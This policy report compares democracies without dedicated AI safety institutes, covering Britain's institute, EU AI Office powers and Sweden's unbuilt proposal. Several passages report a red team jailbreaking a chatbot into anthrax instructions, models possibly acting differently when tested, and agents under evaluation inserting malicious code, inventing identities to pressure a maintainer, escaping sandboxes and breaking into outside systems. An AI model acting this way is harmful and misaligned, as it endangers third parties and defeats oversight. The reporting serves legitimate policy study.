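# Advanced Democracies Without a Dedicated AI Safety Institute

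## What an AI safety institute does and which democracies lack one

An AI safety institute is a state-backed body that mainly evaluates advanced AI models and studies their risks. Britain founded the first in November 2023, and by 2026 the United States, Canada, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, India and others had comparable bodies. The institutes concentrate on frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Their evaluations are structured tests of what a model can do, how it behaves and how well its safeguards hold.

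The companies that build frontier models also test them, and a government without its own testers has to trust their results. Rishi Sunak, the prime minister who created the British institute, gave this as his reason in The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026): "Companies can't be left to mark their own homework."

Many wealthy democracies have not set up an AI safety institute like Britain's. Some left the work to cybersecurity agencies, standards bodies, research institutes or regulators. European Union members could also point to the EU AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act. Australia and Germany at first did without an institute but changed course, Australia in November 2025 and Germany in June 2026. Whether the others lost anything by waiting depends on what an institute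 can do that existing agencies cannot, and Britain's has the longest record to judge by.

### How the British institute works

Kore and Dhawan's *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes* traces the idea of such an institute to April 2023, when the British government set up a small expert taskforce on foundation models. These are the large general-purpose systems on which companies build their products. That year Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in Downing Street. He later told The New York Times that the pace of development "was surprising even to them". According to Kore and Dhawan, all three companies promised him pre-release access, which would let an outside body test a model before the public could use it. That November, at the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, he announced the institute that grew out of the taskforce.

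An AI safety institute tests models in several ways. Automated tests run a model through large sets of tasks to find any dangerous skills. In red-teaming, experts attack the model's safeguards. Kore and Dhawan also list "human uplift" studies, which measure how much a model helps a person do something harmful, and tests of agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision.

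In May 2026, The New York Times watched four red-team experts ask a chatbot for the ingredients of anthrax, which it refused to give. They then used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts until it gave them a list of materials and step-by-step instructions. The team passes such findings to the developer, which tries to fix the problem and reports back. Testing continues after release. WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that the institute was evaluating the latest generation of models.

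The institute does not declare any model safe, and its methods have known weaknesses. Kore and Dhawan cite researchers at the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, who pointed out that developers can game a test by training the model on the test's questions. The same researchers warned that a small change to a product can alter its behaviour unpredictably, so a result for one version may not hold for the next. Some of the safety institute's research bears on whether models detect that they are being tested and behave differently. If they do, a good test result might not show how a model behaves in ordinary use.

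Testing can also cause harm. *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* (Wählisch, 2026) describes a July 2026 incident in which agents under evaluation at the British institute took unauthorised actions on the live internet. One tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and invented false identities to pressure a maintainer into accepting it. The institute had deliberately given the agent internet access and had not actively monitored it. Its own staff discovered the incident and made it public. The incident suggests that this work takes considerable skill, which matters to governments considering whether to assign it to an existing regulator.

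Besides testing, the AI Security Institute does research and funds research by others. It lists more than £15 million in grants, work on how to oversee systems that may not behave as intended, and an open-source testing tool called Inspect.

The UK's AI Security Institute also advises ministers. The clearest example is *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), which its directors published on 30 November 2026. They told Burnham that current safety techniques "have significant limitations", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. They also believed, while stressing their uncertainty, that AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee them. Burnham took that conclusion to a parliamentary committee the same day. 10 Downing Street also said, in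 *We need to draw a line in the sand*, that he was opening the institute's expertise to other countries. The offer may be very valuable to a state without an institute, but London decides what to share.

### What it cannot do

The institute has no regulatory power. It can find a dangerous capability, Wählisch writes, but it cannot make a company strengthen its safeguards, delay a release or submit a model for more tests. In July 2025 a Labour minister, Feryal Clark, was asked in a written parliamentary question whether the institute would get statutory powers. She replied that existing regulators should deal with most AI systems at the point of use, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), which reproduces her answer. In late November 2026 the Prime Minister was still asking companies to be transparent and offering them the institute's help with independent evaluation,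 which suggests the arrangement was still voluntary.

Access therefore depends on goodwill, and Wählisch warns that an institute that criticises a developer too sharply may lose access to that developer's next model. Companies can mention government testing in their own reports without disclosing what the testers found or what changed as a result. The institute claims privileged access to companies' development approaches, but The New York Times reported that its researchers do not receive information about how developers train the top models. Both may be accurate if the access is partial, but outsiders cannot check because the institute shares much of its research only with certain agencies and companies.

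Developers cooperate partly because they get something back. Xander Davies, who leads the red team, said that companies "actually strengthen their system with us". *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, a 2024 brief from the Brussels think tank CFG, reports that some developers said they worked with the British institute because it did the best work, not because it was first, though CFG calls this evidence anecdotal. If that is right, a state gains access by employing people whom developers find useful, rather than by passing a law or designating an authority, which makes money and staff central to the comparison.

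### Budget, staff and pay

The British institute reports funding of £66 million per financial year, with long-term commitments and priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing capacity. The New York Times put total government backing at £360 million. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced a further £120 million in October 2026, so the yearly figure should rise by an amount that depends on how many years the new money covers. The American counterpart receives about $10 million a year, roughly one-eighth of the British budget according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, an Associated Press report.

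The New York Times reported that the institute had roughly 100 employees, but the institute says it has more than 100 technical staff as well as policy, operations and strategy teams, so the total is probably higher. Staff come from the intelligence services, universities and AI companies. Pay below the senior leadership goes up to £145,000 a year, which is high for the British civil service but low for the AI industry; some recruits turned down packages worth millions. The chair, the investor Ian Hogarth, sold his stake in Anthropic after he joined, to avoid a conflict of interest.

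The institute's leadership and its place in government both changed during 2026. Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell are now its directors. Jade Leung, who was chief technology officer and helped establish the institute, became vice-chair in the autumn (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). In July, Burnham moved responsibility for the institute from the science and technology department to the Cabinet Office, at the centre of government (Cabinet Office, *Machinery of Government changes*).

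### What counts as a dedicated institute

Almost every rich country has some agency that works on AI risk. In this report, a dedicated AI safety institute is a body with its own mandate, staff and budget for evaluating advanced models and studying their risks. Existing agencies that have been given AI duties do not qualify, such as a telecoms regulator that handles AI complaints or a cybersecurity centre that publishes advice on chatbots.

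Legal form is not part of the test. The British institute has never been a separate legal entity; it sits inside a government department, and yet it has its own people and its own money. (There may still be good practical reasons for a separate form. Pralle, Frei and colleagues (2026), in *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute*, tie pay and flexibility to their case for making the German institute a GmbH, a private limited company.)

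France is the borderline case. Its National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security, known by the French initials INESIA, was set up in early 2025 and brings together four existing organisations without creating a new legal entity. They are the national cybersecurity agency ANSSI, the computer science institute Inria, the metrology laboratory LNE, and PEReN, a government office that analyses digital platforms. Wählisch describes their fields as cybersecurity, digital research, technical testing and regulation. INESIA passes the first part of the test because it has its own name and mandate. Whether it passes the other two is less clear, because the testers belong to the member bodies, which have other work and their own priorities. That looks more like coordination than an institute with its own staff.

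The French arrangement spared the government from staffing a laboratory from scratch, and LNE had tested AI systems for years before people began discussing safety institutes. On a strict reading, France has no dedicated institute as of December 2026 and would belong in the table below. The table omits it because France, unlike the states listed, has a body that exists for this purpose and represents it abroad.

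An institute's name is a poor guide to what it does, especially in some languages other than English. English distinguishes safety, roughly protection against accidents and unintended behaviour, from security, protection against people who mean harm. Britain drew on this distinction in February 2025, when it renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, wrote to a parliamentary committee that the new name better reflected a focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks and serious crime (Kyle, 2025). Kore and Dhawan note that the institute also dropped bias and freedom of speech from its remit.

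German uses one word, *Sicherheit*, for both safety and security, and Swedish uses *säkerhet*. A change like Britain's, from "Safety" to "Security", would not show in a German or Swedish name. Translators have to choose, so Wählisch calls the new German body an AI Security Institute, while Pralle and colleagues call it an AI Safety and Security Institute. Two ministries can also both support a *Sicherheitsinstitut* while one has in mind a laboratory for frontier models and the other an office for cyber defence.

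### The Seoul statement and the network

The Seoul Statement of Intent of May 2024 is the closest thing to an international promise on AI safety institutes. Ten states and the EU backed it at the AI summit in South Korea: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. They commended work to create or expand public bodies for AI safety, including safety institutes. They also said they intended to bring their testing methods closer together, share information about models and incidents where appropriate, and build a network among their institutions.

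The statement was not binding and did not require anyone to found an institute. As CFG observed, each signatory could interpret for itself what "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI meant and how an institute should pursue it.

The signatories moved at different speeds. Around September 2024, CFG found that five of them (Australia, Canada, Germany, Italy and South Korea) had not announced much detail about their plans. When the network first met, in San Francisco in November 2024, Canada had launched its institute only days before and South Korea was about to open one. Australia, Germany and Italy had no institute. INESIA did not yet exist, so France took part through its existing evaluation work. As far as published comparisons show, Italy is the only one of CFG's five that had neither founded nor announced an institute by December 2026.

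Signing the statement, joining the network and having an institute are separate things. The network's founding members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Australia joined a year before it announced an institute, and Kenya joined without having signed in Seoul. Germany and Italy signed but were not founding members. The EU is represented by its AI Office, although CFG argued in 2024 that the office is not really a safety institute because it is a regulator with a broad remit.

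The network began as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In December 2025 the same ten members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. "Safety" had already been dropped from several titles, so the model was changing before some governments had built an institute. Britain replaced the word in February 2025. Later that year the Trump administration renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, with a mission that Wählisch describes as weighted towards national security, innovation and competitiveness. By November 2026 the American body was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

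### Democracies without a dedicated institute

The table below covers fourteen high-income democracies that had no dedicated institute in December 2026. Such lists go out of date quickly and are sometimes wrong when published. After the Paris summit of February 2025, Kore and Dhawan counted Germany in a "second wave" of emerging institutes, more than a year before the German government decided to found one. None of the fourteen states is on the most recent list, Wählisch's from September 2026, or on the shorter one The New York Times published in May. "None known" in the last column is based on their absence from these two lists. It does not mean that a government has ruled out an institute, and the table could be missing a plan announced late in the autumn.

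| State | Body that does the nearest work | Seoul signatory | Announced plan for an institute, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austria | RTR, the broadcasting and telecoms regulator, which runs an AI advice desk | No | None known |
| Belgium | BIPT, the telecoms and postal regulator | No | None known |
| Denmark | Agency for Digital Government | No | None known |
| Finland | Traficom, the transport and communications agency | No | None known |
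| Ireland | Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment | No | An office to coordinate enforcement of the AI Act; no testing institute known |
| Italy | National Cybersecurity Agency and Agency for Digital Italy | Yes | None known |
| Netherlands | Data Protection Authority and Authority for Digital Infrastructure | No | None known |
| New Zealand | Ministry of Business, Innovation and Employment; National Cyber Security Centre | No | None known |
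| Norway | Communications Authority and Digitalisation Agency | No | None known |
| Poland | NASK, a state research institute for networks and cybersecurity | No | A commission to supervise AI; no testing institute known |
| Spain | AESIA, the AI supervision agency | No | None known |
| Sweden | RISE, the state-owned research institute | No | An institute proposed, not built |
| Switzerland | Federal Office of Communications; the technical universities in Zurich and Lausanne | No | None known |
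| Taiwan | AI Evaluation Center, under the digital ministry | No | None known |

The table omits Germany because its government decided on 8 June 2026 to found an institute, although by September it had not chosen a site or settled the institute's mandate. It omits Israel because the country's position is too unclear to classify. Kore and Dhawan counted Israel among the states with a forthcoming institute, but Wählisch did not include it.

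Ten of the fourteen are EU members. In most of those, the closest equivalent to a safety institute is, or is due to become, a market surveillance authority, which enforces the AI Act for AI systems sold or used in its country. These authorities have legal power over companies, which the British institute lacks. They oversee products, such as a program that sorts job applications, while the AI Office in Brussels oversees the general-purpose models underneath. Their inspectors need to know the law and the product, but not how to break a frontier model's safeguards, and few governments would pay them what people with that skill can earn.

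Taiwan comes closer to the British model than the others do because its centre tests language models directly, but it does so mainly to judge whether products are trustworthy, not to look for dangerous capabilities in frontier models. Taiwan's absence from the Seoul list is weak evidence of its policy, since its diplomatic position keeps it out of most declarations between states.

Ireland plans an office to coordinate the many regulators that share enforcement of the AI Act. In Poland, a government draft law would create a commission to supervise the market. Both bodies are easy to mistake for safety institutes, the Polish one partly because its title includes *bezpieczeństwo*, which can mean either safety or security.

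## The EU AI Office and the limits of relying on it

Ten of the fourteen states without an institute belong to the EU. Unlike New Zealand and Switzerland, their governments can justify not having one by pointing to an EU body that already has the legal power to test the most advanced models. A national institute would compete with that body for a small pool of specialists and could not force any developer to cooperate.

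The Dutch government's April 2026 letter to parliament, *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Economische Zaken en Klimaat* (2026), confirms that member states supervise every category except general-purpose models. These range from lifts and medical devices to software for schools. Member states are not responsible for testing frontier models, so a government can comply fully with the AI Act without employing anyone able to test them.

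### The AI Act's powers over frontier models

The Act puts duties on providers, the companies that develop a model and place it on the EU market. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, a guide run by the non-profit Future of Life Institute, every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build products on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of models with systemic risk, the legal category for the most capable ones, must also evaluate the models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect them against cyber-attack. Releasing such a model under an open licence does not lift these duties, as Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) points out.

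Article 3(65) of the Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models that has a significant impact on the Union market. The impact may come from a model's wide reach, or from foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The harm must be able to spread at scale through the chain of companies that build on the model. In its questions and answers on the Act, the European Commission describes systemic risks more simply, as risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced models at any given time, or from others with an equivalent impact.

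Under Article 51, a model is presumed to fall into the category if its developer used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (ten trillion trillion arithmetic steps) to train it. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. The Commission can also add models below the threshold to the category.

Computation is only a rough proxy for danger. Pralle and colleagues argue that a national institute should also watch specialised models that could cause comparable harm. Their example is genome language models, which learn from genetic sequences and could help someone design a dangerous pathogen.

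Article 88, reproduced in activeMind.legal's *Article 88*, gives the Commission sole power to supervise and enforce the rules for general-purpose models, and the Commission entrusts this work to the AI Office. National market surveillance authorities may ask the Commission to use these powers when their own tasks require it, but cannot use them themselves. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, widened the Office's exclusive powers. With some exceptions, the Office now also supervises AI systems whose maker built the underlying model, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT.

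A scientific panel of independent experts can prompt the Office to act. Under Article 90, the panel may issue a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or belongs in the systemic-risk category. An alert needs a simple majority, which is 31 votes if the panel has 60 members, as Arab48 reports. The Office then has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers.

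The mildest of those powers is the power to request information. *Article 91*, on the European Commission's AI Act site, lets the Commission demand a provider's documentation and any other information it needs to judge compliance. The request must set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

*Article 92*, on the same European Commission site, also allows the Office to test a model itself. The Office may do so to check compliance when the answers to a request for information were insufficient, or to investigate "systemic risks at Union level" in the most capable models. Before any such test, it must consult the AI Board, on which the member states sit.

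The European Commission has access rights that Britain's institute lacks. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), it may ask for access to source code, to the servers that host the model and to the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves. It may ask for every level of access that the provider's own employees have. It may also require the provider to switch off logging so that the company cannot watch what the testers try.

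The Commission may appoint outside experts to do the testing, but it must first consider whether they share owners, managers or staff with any provider, and whether they have had contracts with one in at least the previous twelve months. The rule protects against conflicts of interest, but it may also leave fewer experts to choose from, because experienced evaluators have often worked for developers.

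Article 93 lets the Commission request that a provider comply with the Act, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can request risk reduction only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk at EU level. In urgent cases the Commission can order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings, and these can include keeping a model off the market. This requires evidence, at least on first examination, that the provider has broken the Act, so a dangerous capability alone may not be enough.

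Fines under Article 101 can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers risk a fine if they break the Act's rules, ignore a request for information or a requested measure, or refuse access for an evaluation. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply.

### The Office's record since August 2026

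The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* says the Office sent those requests on 24 August. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, describes the Office's approach before August as very cooperative. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates the requests to Saturday 29 August. That is probably the date of the announcement, since Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, posted about them on LinkedIn that weekend.

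Some of the requests dealt with security, independent evaluation and the monitoring of models in use. Others dealt with copyright and went to companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor joined informal talks with the Office. Sources disagree on how many companies received each kind. Boursorama counts more than thirty companies across both subjects, while Arab48 says the thirty-odd replies were about safety and security. Mondaq, which describes the two groups in most detail, counts more than thirty companies in the copyright group alone. If Mondaq is right, most of the first wave was about copyright, and possibly only a few developers had to answer questions about dangerous models.

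The Office's letters appear to be binding, although they are titled "Simple request for information". Under the Omnibus's rules for AI systems, a company may ignore a "simple request", but any answer it gives must be correct. Article 91, which covers models, contains no such option, so the provider has to supply the information.

The requests are also the only binding step the Office is known to have taken. As far as public reporting shows, by early December 2026 it had not opened formal proceedings, carried out a compulsory evaluation or fined anyone. Arab48 stresses that the requests do not establish that any company broke the law.

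Two incidents gave the requests some urgency. In July an agent running on two OpenAI models escaped from its test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Later that month Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations during tests. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report of 14 October, both companies had volunteered documents about the incidents, but the Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests.

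Legal experts dispute whether the AI Act applies to the incidents. One likely reason is that the Act covers providers that place a model on the EU market, and these agents were taking part in the companies' own tests. The dispute matters to every state that relies on the Office, because the summer's worst incidents happened during testing. If the Act applies only once a model is on the market, the Office may have to wait until then to act, while Britain's institute already sees some models during testing. The Office also cannot yet enforce the Act on models released before August 2025, because their providers have until August 2027 to comply.

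In September the Commission was still building the means to test models itself. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), which summarises a report by the German technology site Heise, describes plans for secure test environments so that the Commission would not have to rely on providers' own information. The Commission said it was in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about this. In the meantime it could use outside experts, either recruited through a public call or taken directly from the scientific panel.

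### Staff and budget

The Office's powers are easier to establish than its capacity. The Omnibus added a paragraph to the AI Act requiring that the Office receive adequate resources to enforce it. A recital in the law's preamble calls for enough permanent staff with technical expertise. Neither passage specifies a headcount or a sum, and the EU's ordinary budget procedure still applies, so the Office's resources depend on later spending decisions. The passages suggest that legislators worried about staffing. Mätzler reports one relevant appointment, a lead scientific adviser to support the testing and evaluation of models.

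Meanwhile the Office's duties have grown. The Omnibus made it responsible for AI systems built into very large online platforms and search engines, and for arranging checks on certain high-risk systems before they go on sale. It may also run a regulatory sandbox, where companies try out new products under supervision. Mätzler adds that the Office has opened a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for companies that build on others' models. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that since 2 December 2026 the Office has shared enforcement of a ban on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images.

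The AI Office's enforcement work takes lawyers and investigators, and some of it takes engineers, while the British institute's technical staff have no enforcement duties. A government that relies on the Office needs to know how many of the Office's staff could break a frontier model's safeguards, which a total headcount would not show.

### The national security gap

Even a well-staffed Office would leave part of the work undone, because its mandate does not cover national security. Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union makes national security the "sole responsibility" of each member state. Article 2(3) of the AI Act leaves the states' national security powers untouched and exempts AI systems that companies supply exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

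Pralle and colleagues use this division to argue for a German institute alongside the Office. They point out that the Act defines systemic risk by its impact on the Union market and by harms that spread at scale, not by any single member state's exposure.

The EU AI Act's definition of systemic risk includes effects on public security, so the Office can study whether a model makes cyber-attacks easier. But it has no duty to assess the risk a model poses to a particular country's hospitals, ports or power stations, and it does not advise that country's government on its defences. Both tasks are part of the purpose of an institute like the British one.

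### An example: one country's power grid

Suppose a new general-purpose model is on sale across the EU. A member state without an institute learns from a foreign intelligence service that the model is unusually good at helping people attack the control equipment in that state's power grid.

The Office may test the model, with all the access described above, if it has a legal ground. The compliance ground applies only if the provider has already given insufficient answers to a request for information. The systemic-risk ground requires a danger at EU level. Europe's grids are connected and a blackout can cross borders, so the Office might well accept that the danger qualifies. This would be harder to argue if the weakness lay in ageing equipment that only one country still uses.

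The state can ask the Office to act only through its market surveillance authority, which may make the request where its own tasks require it. A sympathetic official in Brussels could interpret that requirement loosely, but the authority's tasks concern AI products. The scientific panel could also raise an alert if enough of its members were allowed to see the evidence and found it convincing, but foreign intelligence usually comes with limits on who may read it.

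The Omnibus leaves AI systems in critical infrastructure to national authorities, and under the Dutch plan two existing inspectorates would share their supervision. This covers systems that help run the infrastructure, such as an AI component that keeps a substation within safe limits. It doesn't cover a chatbot that someone uses to attack the substation from outside. The AI Office supervises that chatbot if the same developer made both it and the underlying model.

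Article 88 does not prevent the state from testing the model too, because it reserves only supervision and enforcement for the Commission, not research. Germany plans its institute on this basis, with a non-regulatory mandate. A state without an institute could test the public version of the model, or whatever the developer chose to share, if it had people who knew how. Its testers would also need to know the grid's weak points, which a government would probably share more readily with its own security-cleared staff than with officials in Brussels or a contractor the Commission had chosen.

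If the Office runs the test, it learns the result first. It must consult the AI Board beforehand, so the member states' representatives would know that it was planning an evaluation, but Article 92 does not require it to tell them what it found. A national authority can obtain information about a model if it needs that information to finish investigating a high-risk AI system built on the model, but this case involves no such system. Confidentiality rules also bind the outside experts.

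The Office could still warn the government informally, and it would be very unlikely to keep quiet about an imminent attack. A partial warning is the more likely problem. The Office might mention a general risk to industrial control systems but leave out the details that the grid's engineers need, and the state would have no right to them.

The power to act is split in the same way. Only the Commission can use the AI Act to make the developer add safeguards or withdraw the model. The state can order the grid operator to replace or disconnect equipment, open a criminal investigation and call on its intelligence services. These measures might protect the grid sooner than action against the developer, but they depend on technical findings that the Office holds.

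### The case for relying on the Office

This example shows reliance on the EU AI Office at its weakest. But many of the dangers that safety institutes study are the same in every country. A model that helps a beginner make a nerve agent in Vienna will do so in Lisbon too, so there is little point in ten governments each paying to discover it. A country the size of Denmark or Finland would struggle to match the British institute's budget. Ten small institutes would also ask the same few developers for the same access, and most would have little to offer in return.

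The Office's legal powers are a further reason for member states to rely on it. A developer that refuses access for an Article 92 evaluation risks a fine, and the Commission can ultimately restrict the model's sale across the EU, which no single member state could credibly threaten to do.

This case depends on the Office using its powers, and so far it has only asked questions. It has had those powers for just four months, and the law allows it to go much further. Still, a government that decided in 2024 or 2025 to leave frontier models to Brussels was relying on a regulator that could not enforce the rules until August 2026.

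### The case against

The EU AI Office may not have enough capacity for governments to rely on it. Its duties are growing, its resources are uncertain, and its test environments were still under construction in September. Even if it tests well, confidentiality may keep its findings from the ministry that needs them.

Developers may also be less open with a body that can fine them. Pralle and colleagues raise this worry about Germany, where the institute's first staff come from the cybersecurity office and the Federal Network Agency, which coordinates enforcement of the AI Act there. A developer that shared information voluntarily might fear that the agency would use it to ask the Commission to act. The worry applies more directly to the AI Office, which is itself the enforcer.

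The Office's power to compel access does not fully replace companies' goodwill, because compulsion works best when the Office already knows what to ask for. It could learn this from informal conversations, such as an engineer mentioning that a model did something strange last week, but companies tend to keep such conversations away from regulators.

There is little evidence that developers are withholding information from the Office. The Office found the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered after the summer incidents insufficient, which could be a sign of withholding but could equally reflect haste. Both companies have signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, which includes a chapter on safety and security. The Commission has said that it will concentrate on whether signatories keep to the code, an advantage that gives them some reason to be open.

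Pralle and colleagues propose that the German institute pass only general findings to the two authorities and keep confidential information about individual developers to itself. In a state without an institute, the only officials who deal with AI companies may be the ones who enforce the Act, so a developer may have no one in government it can warn in confidence.

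## Sweden: an institute proposed and not built

In November 2024, a government-appointed commission recommended that Sweden create a national institute for AI security rather than leaving frontier models to the EU AI Office. The finance ministry consulted on the proposal, but the AI strategy the government published in February 2026 left it out. Sweden still had no dedicated institute in December 2026. The public consultation replies include objections from agencies and research bodies, but not from the ministers who made the decision.

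### What the commission proposed

The government set up the AI Commission in December 2023, about a month after the Bletchley summit, and asked it how to strengthen the development and use of AI "in a sustainable and safe way". The industrialist Carl-Henric Svanberg chaired it, and most members came from companies and universities. The commission had until July 2025 but delivered its report in November 2024 because it thought the decisions were urgent. The AI Commission (2024) was most worried that Sweden was falling behind. The country had dropped from 17th to 25th place in Tortoise Media's Global AI Index in one year. The Swedish original was printed in the government's series of inquiry reports as SOU 2025:12 (AI-kommissionen, 2025).

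The institute was one of 75 proposals, in a chapter on AI and societal security that deals mostly with hostile states, disinformation, organised crime and IT failures. Its main task would be to conduct and promote research on the security risks of AI. It would also publish an annual report with recommendations and write guidelines for using and developing AI safely. If its research showed that a risk was imaginary or exaggerated, it would have "a clear remit to point it out".

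The commission wanted the institute to be an independent government agency that could also seek outside funding. It would sit close to KTH, the technical university in Stockholm, and to Cybercampus Sweden, a national centre for cybersecurity research and training based there. An expert council would advise the institute and the government, with members from universities, business and the security agencies, including the signals intelligence agency FRA, the Armed Forces, the Security Service and the civil contingencies agency MSB. The council might have closed part of the national security gap that the AI Office leaves.

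Running the institute would cost SEK 30 million (Swedish kronor) a year, or about €2.6 million at the exchange rate the commission used elsewhere in its report. A research fund of another SEK 50 million would pay universities and other research institutes to work with it. The commission also wanted a separate SEK 50 million a year for research on AI and cybersecurity at Cybercampus.

These sums are small for an AI safety institute. At the top of the British institute's pay scale, SEK 30 million would cover roughly fifteen people and leave nothing for equipment. The commission suggested that the institute could host a testing laboratory, but it expected the money for that to come from a larger investment in computing power. It also saw reasons for partnerships with the big AI companies, though it did not ask for pre-release access or for tests of particular frontier models. At least in its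 first years, the institute would probably have been a research institute with some ability to test models.

The commission argued mainly that Sweden needed evidence, because people were worried about AI and the state had no body responsible for finding out which worries were justified. It accepted that concerns about existential risk, the possibility that AI could threaten humanity's survival, had to be taken into account, but regretted that parts of the public debate had focused on "speculative risks with very low probability". It treated its doubts about extreme risks as part of the case for an institute.

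The commission also argued that Sweden could take a leading role in diplomacy, "not least within the EU", since several countries already had institutes and had agreed in Seoul to work together. It noted that the AI Office would carry out the tasks of a safety institute, among other things, yet it called a Swedish institute "particularly urgent" because of the Office. It did not explain why, but it may have thought that a member state with its own experts would have more influence in Brussels.

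### The consultation

The finance ministry sent the report out for comment on 4 March 2025, and agencies, universities and interest groups replied in late May and early June.

The clearest objection came from RISE, the state-owned research institute, in its *Remissvar avseende AI-kommissionens slutbetänkande AI-kommissionens Färdplan för Sverige (SOU 2025:12)* (2025) of 4 June. RISE distinguished AI safety, which it described as developing AI that does no harm and keeps to its purpose, from cybersecurity, which deals with intrusions and attacks. It agreed that AI safety mattered and said that very little money went into it worldwide, but it opposed a new institute because it thought one would take a long time and a very large effort to get working.

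RISE wanted the government to fund a long-term national programme of applied research instead. The programme would bring together RISE, universities, public bodies and companies, and include a national "sandbox" for trying out AI with a focus on safety. RISE had already invited organisations to join an "AI alliance" for this purpose and thought it would bring results faster.

RISE stood to gain from this alternative. It would take part in the programme, it had started the alliance, and elsewhere in its reply it offered itself as a neutral party that could verify AI systems. Its objection may still be right, since a research institute should know how long it takes to build one, but this interest is a reason to check it against other evidence.

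The defence research agency FOI also opposed a new agency, for different reasons. In FOI's *Remissvar gällande AI-kommissionens Färdplan för Sverige (SOU 2025:12)* (2025), dated 2 June, it agreed that AI safety was ultimately a matter for government agencies. It thought the state should use the ones it had. FOI complained that the commission had overlooked its work, so that the state risked spending money inefficiently. (The commission did name FOI once, as a participant in a cyber defence centre at KTH.)

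FOI proposed strengthening its own research on AI in safety-critical activities and asked for a leading role in coordinating the field. It pointed out that it could handle classified information, had links to both military and civilian research, and regularly represented Sweden in NATO and EU settings. A body testing whether a model could help someone attack the power grid would need all three. FOI objected to the proposed fund, arguing that a body that does research should not also hand out research money. It suggested that the Swedish Research Council and the innovation agency Vinnova manage the money.

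Several replies supported the institute. KTH backed both the institute and the fund in its *Färdplan för Sverige (SOU 2025:12)* (2025). The institute would have been next to KTH, and the separate Cybercampus grant would have paid for a new research department there. Chalmers, the technical university in Gothenburg, also supported the institute but wanted to host it. Its *Yttrande angående betänkandet AI-kommissionens Färdplan för Sverige (SOU 2025:12)* argued that Swedish AI expertise was not confined to one place and that an institute in Gothenburg could work closely with Cybercampus.

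In its *Remissvar på SOU 2025:12 AI-kommissionens Färdplan för Sverige*, the Psychological Defence Agency (Myndigheten för psykologiskt försvar), which counters foreign influence campaigns, supported the institute and its own seat on the expert council. It thought the institute would improve understanding of AI and could become an important platform for its own work. FOI, by contrast, wanted existing bodies to do the institute's work. The defence procurement agency, FMV, was broadly positive about the commission's proposals as a whole in its *Svar på remiss av betänkandet AI-kommissionens Färdplan för Sverige* (2025).

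RISE, FOI, KTH, Chalmers and the Psychological Defence Agency each preferred an arrangement that gave it a role, so the number of replies for and against the institute is weak evidence of its merits.

### Would an institute have been too slow to build?

RISE's objection has some basis. The commission admitted that Sweden had few AI specialists in the short term and would have to recruit leading researchers from abroad. Pay would also have been a problem. The commission had also proposed that the Tax Agency and the Social Insurance Agency build a shared AI service for the public sector. KTH argued that this project needed a world-class team and that neither agency could offer the salaries or the research environment to attract one. An institute with SEK 30 million a year would have had to compete for some of the same people.

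Britain announced its institute about seven months after setting up the taskforce, so starting one need not take years. But Britain had the prime minister's personal backing and far more money, and it did not create a separate agency. The Swedish commission wanted an independent agency, which needs its own management and administration before it can do much else.

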